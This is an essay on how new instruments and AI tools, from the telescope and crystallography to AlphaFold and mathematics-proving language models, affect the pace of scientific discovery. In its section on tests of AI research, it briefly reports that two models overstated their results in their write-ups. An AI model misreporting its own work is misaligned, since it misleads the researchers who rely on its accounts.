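The most recent lag is also the least reliable. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found that the wait between a discovery and its prize has been growing in every field, especially physics. Recent discoveries that already have a prize are therefore the ones committees recognised unusually quickly. They may include too many clear-cut findings from new instruments and too few theories that took decades to confirm.

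A bigger problem is that Krauss, like Harwit, started with successes. The textbook discoveries help show that the results do not merely reflect the taste of Nobel committees, but neither source includes failed projects. Measuring how often a new tool leads to a major discovery would require a list of new tools that includes the useless ones.

Krauss identifies ten tools that contributed most to Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope and the laser, and estimates that the first version of each cost less than $10,000 in 2025 prices. Lawrence's first accelerator prototype cost about $25 at the time. Researchers can build many prototypes at these prices, so there were probably many useless ones that nobody remembers.

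Krauss replies that the odds of making these discoveries were zero before the tools existed. His argument is convincing for tools that open new domains, and it is a good answer to the view that science depends on ideas alone. But a tool can be necessary for a discovery and still be unlikely to produce one.

### Dyson's two kinds of revolution

Freeman Dyson gave ideas more credit, counting about twenty tool-driven revolutions and seven concept-driven ones in the past 500 years. The seven were quantum mechanics and the revolutions he associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud. Riazuddin (2004) repeats these figures in *Role of Mathematics in Physical Sciences* but credits the list of concept-driven revolutions to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. The list was Dyson's, and Dyson complained that Kuhn had generalised from quantum mechanics alone.

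Dyson gave the telescope and X-ray diffraction as his main examples of tools that caused revolutions, but he said he would not attempt a complete list, so nobody can check the figure of twenty. His examples are also debatable. Watson and Crick needed more than X-ray measurements to work out the structure of DNA, and the discovery of Jupiter's moons caused such a stir partly because Copernicus had already argued that the Earth was not the centre of all motion.

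Quantum mechanics, Dyson's clearest case of a revolution in ideas, is just as hard to classify. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900 to explain new measurements of the radiation from hot objects, and AcademicJobs reports that Krauss credits statistical methods with making quantum mechanics possible. Krauss argues in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* that scientific progress is cumulative and does not come mainly through revolutions. Dyson's ratio of about three to one is therefore an experienced physicist's opinion, and another physicist could reasonably reach a different one.

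### Growth of the scientific literature

None of these lists can show whether discovery sped up, because the number of Nobel Prizes awarded each year is nearly fixed. The scientific literature is a continuous record going back to 1665, but only of what scientists publish.

In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), the historian Derek de Solla Price reported that the total number of scientific journals ever founded had grown tenfold every 50 years since about 1750. That is 4.7% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. The total included journals that had closed, so the number in print at any one time was much smaller. His count of physics papers dipped during both world wars, then resumed growing at about its earlier rate.

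In *Growth rates of modern science* (2021), Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz used four large publication databases and found that the scientific literature grew by an average of 4.1% a year, doubling about every 17 years. But the data fitted better when they divided the record into four or five periods with different growth rates. They linked the changes to economic and political events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

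An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz (2015) used the age of the works that modern papers cite to estimate growth. The estimates were less than 1% a year until the mid-1700s, 2% to 3% until the years between the world wars, and 8% to 9% from then until 2010. The last figure is probably too high, because scientists mostly cite recent work. The 500-fold increase in yearly papers between 1900 and 2015 that Narayanan and Kapoor mention averages about 5.6% a year.

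These changes in growth do not closely match the arrival of new scientific instruments. Telescopes and microscopes were already in use when the first journals appeared, yet growth stayed slow for almost another century. It picked up as industry expanded and independent editors entered the market. After 1945, accelerators, electron microscopes and computers spread through science, but governments also greatly increased research funding and universities trained many more scientists.

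The scientific literature probably grew mostly because the number of scientists did. Clancy found that output per author held steady through the twentieth century, which implies that the literature grew about as fast as the number of authors. Sceptics could take this as support for their view, since better tools did not lead each scientist to publish more. But paper counts don't measure importance, so Koch's tuberculosis paper counts the same as one that nobody reads.

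Krauss and colleagues found that the share of papers whose main contribution is a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. The sharpest rise came around 1990, when cheap computers, statistical software and digital instruments were reaching laboratories. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share had been rising by 0.11 percentage points a year, but between 1988 and 1991 it rose by 3.42 points a year.

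Computers probably did change what scientists work on, though the sudden jump could partly reflect a change in the records. Web of Science, one of the study's two databases, has few abstracts for papers published before 1991, and the added abstracts might affect how software classifies later papers by their text. But the share of methods papers also rose in the other database, Scopus, and the rise in medicine came mainly in the late 1990s, which a change in 1991 would not explain. This share doesn't show whether computers also made discoveries come faster.

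### The six cases compared

Individual cases provide better evidence about speed, because some allow a count of one kind of finding before and after a tool improved. These cases don't show the steady shortening of lags that Krauss reports. The telescope's lag in the 1600s was far shorter than protein crystallography's in the 1900s. The availability of whatever else a tool needed explains such differences better than the date does.

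| Tool | Opened a domain or sped up work | Lag | Best measure of acceleration | Strength of evidence | What ended the burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Mainly sped up copying and comparing texts | About 25 years to higher pay for science professors, 93 years to the landmark books of 1543 | Science professors' relative pay rose about 25% in 25 years | Moderate for demand for science, weak for discoveries | No clear burst |
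| Journals and cheap post | Sped up the exchange of results | Weeks for one report, about a century for journals to spread | Cheap post removed about 70% of the link between postage and citations; American biochemists' relative output fell by a third when war cut access | Strong that access matters, weaker that cheaper access adds discoveries | Gains probably shrank as more scientists became connected |
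| Telescope | Opened | 15 months to Jupiter's moons | Four moons in 1610, then bursts of five and four after better instruments | Strong, but based on only 13 moons | Each design reached the faintest objects it could show |
| Microscope | Opened | About 160 years to cell theory, 200 to proof that a bacterium causes a disease | Disease-causing bacteria grown and identified: one before 1882, ten in 1882–89 | Strong for the burst, but culture methods probably deserve more credit than lenses | Most easily grown bacteria had been found |
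| X-ray crystallography | Opened, then sped up | About 1 year for salt, nearly 50 for proteins | New protein folds rose from about 10 a year in 1990 to 55 around 2005 | Strong, since no other method could show protein structures until the 1980s | Common folds became scarce and some proteins would not crystallise |
| Particle accelerators | Mainly opened | About 10 years for the cyclotron, 1 for the Bevatron | Four elementary particles in the 1970s, three since 1990 | Strong for particular discoveries, weak for the overall pace | Rising costs, and no elementary particles found beyond the standard model |

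## AlphaFold and other specialised scientific models

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned from protein structures that crystallographers had spent half a century collecting. It predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while a laboratory might take years to determine it. AlphaFold's effect on science is easier to study than that of most AI tools because its task is well defined and public archives record what biologists did before and after its release.

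### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but no computer could test every shape the chain might take. If each link in a chain of 100 had only three possible positions, there would be

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes

A computer that tested ten trillion shapes a second would need about 10²⁷ years.

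AlphaFold uses evidence from evolution to narrow the search. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit it, so the two tend to vary together across species. AlphaFold starts by collecting related sequences from databases and lining them up to find these patterns.

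*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system then passes information between two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids in the protein, through 48 successive blocks of calculation. It updates the pairs in triangles because distances in a real object must be consistent. For example, if A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. Another part of the system treats each amino acid as a rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the system moves and turns them until they form a structure, then repeats the whole process to refine it. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

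DeepMind trained AlphaFold on experimental structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, then trained a new copy on the experimental structures and the most confident predictions. AlphaFold therefore depended on both a large archive of solved structures and cheap DNA sequencing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold doesn't derive structures from an explicit theory of folding.

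### The 2020 contest and AlphaFold 3

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting protein structures on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Its main score runs from 0 to 100, and its assessors had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the winners' average rarely passed 40 before 2018. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 that year, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error in the path of the protein chain was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method.

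*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports that an academic team came close to this accuracy in 2021. But the team drew on ideas that DeepMind had presented at the contest, so its success doesn't show how long the field would have taken without AlphaFold.

The current version, AlphaFold 3, came out in 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. For single proteins, it is barely better than AlphaFold 2. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* found average scores of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.0 for DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server on 12 single-chain proteins from the 2024 contest. For groups of proteins, Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 had a slight advantage, which disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated many more candidate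 structures.

This suggests that little room for improvement remains on the original problem. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind has since dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising", because the company had achieved what it set out to do. Progress continues on related problems. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery offshoot, announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins.

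### 260 million predictions

EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains more than 260 million predicted structures, about 2,000 times the roughly 130,000 distinct structures that experimenters have solved. Laboratories added roughly 17,000 X-ray and electron-microscopy structures to the Protein Data Bank in 2025. At that rate, they would need about 15,000 years to produce 260 million.

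The comparison makes AlphaFold look better than it is, because a prediction is less reliable than a measurement and many of the proteins are close relatives of one another. Hill and Stein cite a careful check of about 100 structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts one default shape, while an experimenter can measure the shape a protein takes when it binds a particular drug.

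### Do users discover more?

Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than other structural biology researchers with similar earlier records, but published only 2.5% more papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report this in *AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab study of 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures.

The study can't show that AlphaFold caused the difference, because well-funded or ambitious researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. It also treats citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it. DeepMind supported the study financially, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method. Google DeepMind (2025) later said the increase was in "novel" structures, but the 45% to 49% figure covers all submissions.

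The field as a whole did not speed up in the same way. Hill and Stein counted structures by submission date from 2017 to early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, and found almost no change after DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found no change in the number of papers the structural biologists published. But their new projects received 10% more citations, and the gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened.

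AlphaFold changed how crystallographers work by letting them borrow phases from a predicted structure as well as from a solved one. Hill and Stein found that, before AlphaFold, proteins without a similar solved structure were about 40 percentage points less likely to be solved with borrowed phases than proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. Among the crystallographers who used borrowed phases on proteins without a similar solved structure and reported their starting model, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

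Analysis got faster, but researchers did not produce more structures. This fits Amdahl's law, since they still have to make, purify and crystallise each protein. They may also have spent the saved time on harder proteins, which a simple count of structures would miss.

### New proteins or familiar ones

AlphaFold could draw biologists towards proteins that nobody had studied, or towards familiar ones that it predicts well. Hill and Stein tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison of 546,646 proteins. Only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so the predictions gave biologists much more new information about the rest. The study excluded papers that reported structures. It compared percentage growth in papers because proteins with experimental structures had started with at least nine times as many papers each.

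Papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers about solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. For example, if papers on solved proteins grew by 10% and papers on unsolved ones by 34%, the relative gain would be

1.34 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ 22%

This shows a shift in attention, not necessarily more research overall, and AlphaFold may not explain all of the shift. If AlphaFold caused all of a 22% gain, about 18% of the later papers on unsolved proteins would be due to it. But only about 2% of protein papers in 2024 cited AlphaFold's main publications. Many users probably don't cite them, but the gap is large.

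Studies of experimental structures disagree about the direction of the shift. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that the share of structures from unfamiliar proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change appeared only among papers that cited AlphaFold, but researchers who choose an unfamiliar protein already have more reason to use AlphaFold.

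In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For fully covered proteins, submissions of structures rose by 41%, and new structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures did not increase, and structures with new folds became less common. Mohnen and Gans argue that a good prediction makes a first experimental structure less valuable but helps researchers study how the protein moves or binds other molecules.

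The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Sun and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar proteins across the field, while Mohnen and Gans measured how submissions changed for well-predicted proteins relative to others. Work can move between proteins without raising the total, so the 41% could be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat count. But Hill and Stein also found that the average confidence score of the proteins laboratories chose fell by about one point, which is hard to reconcile with a large move towards well-predicted proteins. AlphaFold probably changed which proteins biologists study, but its effect on the choice of experiments remains unsettled.

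None of these studies shows that treatments reach patients sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold as other structural biology papers, but researchers who used AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations across their work. Hill and Stein found that, by 2024, published tests of whether possible drugs bind to proteins had not shifted towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so it is too early to expect a clear answer.

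### Unsolved and invented proteins

For a single protein, AlphaFold is often a work-speeding tool, because a laboratory might have solved the structure with enough time and money. For some proteins, every attempt had failed, and predictions helped experimenters solve several of these structures. Failure was common even in well-organised programmes. Mohnen and Gans report that an American project from 2000 to 2017 obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected. For millions of proteins at once, AlphaFold is a domain-opening tool, because no realistic number of laboratories could have surveyed that many structures.

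The survey helps biologists find connections they had no reason to look for. Hill and Stein describe how Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. The prediction led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea.

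Biologists also use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, which starts with randomly placed amino acids and gradually rearranges them into a plausible protein backbone. A second program chooses a sequence that should fold into that shape, and AlphaFold can check the result before anyone makes the protein. About 19% of the designs tested for binding to chosen targets worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the laboratory's earlier method. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released an AI system whose designed proteins bound their targets in laboratory tests as strongly as treatments need to.

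No search of nature could find these proteins, but researchers were designing proteins before they used AI. In 2003, Baker's group used software based mainly on physics to make a protein with a fold unknown in nature. AI has made this difficult work much faster, and many laboratories can now do it.

AlphaFold's failures show how much it depends on existing evidence. In *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) advise caution with proteins that have few known relatives, including many from viruses. In CASP16, the 2024 prediction contest, more than 30% of the protein complexes were very difficult for all methods. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard, partly because the two proteins have not evolved together and so lack the paired mutations that show where proteins touch. Predictions of how strongly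 a drug would bind were "totally unreliable". AlphaFold also struggles with the effects of single mutations and with proteins that switch between different folds. Biologists still need experiments for many of these problems, which are often the most important for medicine.

### Weather forecasting

AI weather models come closer to simply speeding up existing work. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations on a supercomputer for how air, heat and water move. An AI model learns from decades of past weather to predict conditions a few hours ahead, then repeats that prediction to forecast days ahead.

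In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the world's best physics-based models, began running an AI model alongside it every day. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, though its grid was coarser, with points about 28 km apart instead of 9 km. DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts for the next 15 days. It beat the centre's physics-based equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures, and one chip could produce each forecast in the range in eight minutes.

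Forecasters could already predict the weather over these periods, but AI made the forecasts more accurate and cheaper to produce. The AI models also depended on physics-based models, which helped produce their training data and the description of current weather from which each forecast started. In a 2025 experiment, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained an AI model on data that excluded the stronger tropical cyclones. The model then failed to forecast the strongest storms, which suggests that such models can miss dangerous weather unlike anything in their training data.

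### Disputed materials

Counting predictions as discoveries can be misleading, as work on new materials shows. In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 381,000 that should be especially stable. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. In a related project, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

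Chemists questioned both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained very scarce radioactive elements. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that the Berkeley laboratory had made no new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions at random, but the predictions had assigned each element a fixed position. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the products better.

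Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted, so its predictions had some value. But CASP tested AlphaFold against unpublished experimental results that AlphaFold's developers had no part in choosing, and there was no comparable test of the materials claims before the announcement. In May 2025, MIT also disowned a widely cited paper that had reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, which weakened the evidence that AI speeds up materials research.

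## Language models and research agents

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It can write, reason and program in almost any field, whereas AlphaFold does little besides predict molecular structures. A research agent is a language model that uses tools such as code and search to carry out a research task over many steps. So far, agents have changed mathematics more than any other science. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

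### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which can be described as a puzzle with a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

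Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 10 switches have 1,024 settings and 300 switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists had found shortcuts that avoid trying every setting, but the work still grew exponentially. According to the hypothesis, it always would. For some fixed number c above zero, every method would need at least about

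2^(c × n) steps for n switches

If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would double the work.

The new algorithm breaks this limit. Leaving out constants and a much smaller factor, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give its running time as

2^(n × log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so for any positive c, however small, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(c × n) steps once the puzzle is large enough.

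But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If, for illustration, the logarithms are base 2 and the missing constant is 1, the fraction still equals 1 at 65,536 switches, so the formula gives no gain over trying every setting. It falls to a half only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, or about 10⁷⁷. Engineers already solve many large puzzles of this kind with programs that learn a new rule from each dead end. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predict that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. The new algorithm also gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

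OpenAI checked the refutation in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The Lean version establishes a slightly longer running time, but still one short enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic then published its own refutation. An internal Anthropic model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

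OpenAI also asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Xu (2026) reports in China Science Daily that they worked without pay or confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo described the first version as completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before OpenAI released anything. A working group plans to write a fully readable proof, with an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027, so people will take far longer to understand the result than the AI took to find it.

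The hypothesis mattered mainly because many other results depended on it. For example, suppose a computer searches a network of n people for a group of k who all know one another. The obvious method checks every group of k, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. Theorists had shown that if the hypothesis was true, no method could do much better. A stronger version of the hypothesis supported similar limits for other problems, and the new algorithm refutes that version too.

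The limits may still be correct, because a false assumption can lead to a true conclusion. But theorists now have to prove them in another way or look for faster methods, so the refutation reopened many questions they had considered nearly settled. It also led to new results, including Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the algorithm gives ordinary computers a faster way to simulate hypothetical machines that can guess correct answers.

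Other widely believed limits have similarly weak support. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discuss the conjecture that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero in much less than n² steps. A much faster algorithm for this problem, or for any of some 15 to 20 related ones, would yield much faster algorithms for all of them. One reason to believe the conjecture is that many people have looked for a faster algorithm and failed. But people had also failed to find a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT, so that reason is now less convincing.

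### 372 problems out of 4,000

Earlier that month, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

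The average result took about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the cost of each success was about

3 hours × 4,000 / 372 ≈ 32 hours

That is very little for a problem that mathematicians had left open for years.

In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) highlights several results in theoretical computer science. The model proved the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. It also proved that programs with very little memory gain no extra power from making random choices, and it found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37. Fortnow judged that, if the proofs held up, the field had advanced more in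 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The three are only 0.4% of the total, but no one could have read the rest carefully in one day. Lean would catch a sign error, and the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

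Some proofs are easy to accept on paper but laborious to write in Lean. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of a proof that comes down to one formula. AI could express the difficult argument in Lean without much trouble. The laborious part was proving that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly, which is so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it in an earlier account of the proof. The post cited the result about random choices as lacking a Lean proof, but OpenAI had released one before the post appeared.

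Earlier announcements give a rough idea of the pace. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from August 2026 that took a total of about $2,000 of computing to find. On 28 August the company began training a newer model, which had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The total of 372 came 15 days later.

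These figures don't give a precise rate of discovery, because the last one includes partial progress and OpenAI chose when to announce its results. There is also no standard count of the important problems mathematicians solved each year before AI. But the rise is too large to be explained by how the problems were counted, and much of it is clearly due to AI, since people had tried and failed for years to solve many of these problems.

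One famous result cost much more than the others. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI had the result checked in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars and reports questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research on the problem. If those mathematicians were already close to a solution, AI saved less time than the age of the problem suggests.

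### Easy solutions and unread proofs

Some of these problems may have been easier than people thought. In May 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using known tools in an area where nobody seems to have tried them. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it becomes known as hard, and expects AI to find easy solutions to more of these problems.

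In the earlier model, such solutions were already in S, the pool of reachable discoveries, and AI raised r, the fraction of the remaining discoveries that researchers make each year. If most of AI's results are of this kind, the pace should fall as the easy solutions run out. The proofs of November 2026 show no sign of a slowdown, but a few months is too short to judge.

For now, mathematicians have more results than they can absorb. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the October release the "Mathocalypse" (Aaronson, 2026). When the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later appeared, he wrote that the "endless buffet" was continuing while people struggled to digest the earlier courses. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data and says OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds"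 who organise groups to make sense of the results.

A reader can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) recall that Fortnow, as a new graduate student in 1985, spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten manuscript. When Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none to offer. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true so that they can use the idea elsewhere. However, human proofs are often badly written too, and readers can now ask a language model to explain a difficult step.

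### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists in many fields use language models. In January 2026, roughly 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). That figure includes students and doesn't measure how much research these users produced.

In September 2026, scientists sent 40,363 papers to arXiv, a website where they share work before peer review, roughly double the number two years earlier. That implies growth of about 41% a year, whereas the scientific literature as a whole has historically grown by about 4%. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the cap a stopgap in response to AI. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv reported that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October,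 according to Times Higher Education.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in Science, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how much language models contribute to such growth. They studied about 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). They detected AI-assisted text using the differences in wording between abstracts from before ChatGPT and versions that a language model had rewritten. They treated an author's first AI-assisted abstract as the start of language-model use, then compared the later change in that author's output with the change among authors who showed no sign of using a language model.

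After authors started using language models, they posted an estimated 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than they otherwise would have. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the website. Language models probably save more time for people who did not grow up writing English.

The estimates may be too high. A scientist might start using a language model because several projects are ready to write up, and an author who posts many papers gives the detector more chances to flag one. The data also end before research agents were in wide use. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted, so editors can no longer judge much about the quality of the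 research from polished prose.

Universities face a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal from a group of computer science theorists that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. The theorists also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works.

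*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) covers a longer period and every kind of AI, from early machine learning to language models. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The study found, as The Biologist reported, that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. It also found that they became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than other scientists.

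To measure the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. AI papers covered a range 4.63% narrower than equally large samples of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same conventional one. The range of topics is probably narrower because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists towards established topics.

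As with AlphaFold, differences between scientists who adopted AI and those who didn't probably explain part of the threefold gap in output. The loss of breadth is small, and most of the AI in the study was very different from modern research agents.

### Two tests of AI research

AI research takes place on computers, so it seems a natural task for agents. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether language models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had invented and the models had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

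Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may be hard to convince about their own subject. Still, the study suggests that agents can run experiments competently without producing research that experts accept.

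These failures are consistent with the successes in mathematics. A mathematician can give an agent an exact statement to prove, so it is clear what counts as success. A researcher who wants a better training method has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive test and whether a small improvement is real or due to chance.

### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics suits AI because failed attempts use little time and material. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The same number of failed laboratory experiments would have taken years and a great deal of material. The employee asked Claude to try again, and about 60 agents worked for a day and a half, running thousands of numerical checks. Anthropic reports that they found a new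 bound related to the hypothesis but did not prove it.

Automatic checking also helps companies train their models. A computer can mark huge numbers of attempted proofs or calculations, and the companies can use the marks to improve the next model. Biology has far fewer questions whose answers a computer can mark without an experiment.

Mathematicians also need no laboratory, so AI can speed up a larger share of their work. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share f of a project s times faster, then

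overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose AI does the thinking a hundred times faster. If thinking takes 95% of the time in a mathematics project, the whole project becomes about 17 times faster. If it takes 5%, as in Blekhman's example, the project becomes only about 1.05 times faster. These shares are illustrative. In mathematics, checking and explaining a proof would take up much of the other 5%.

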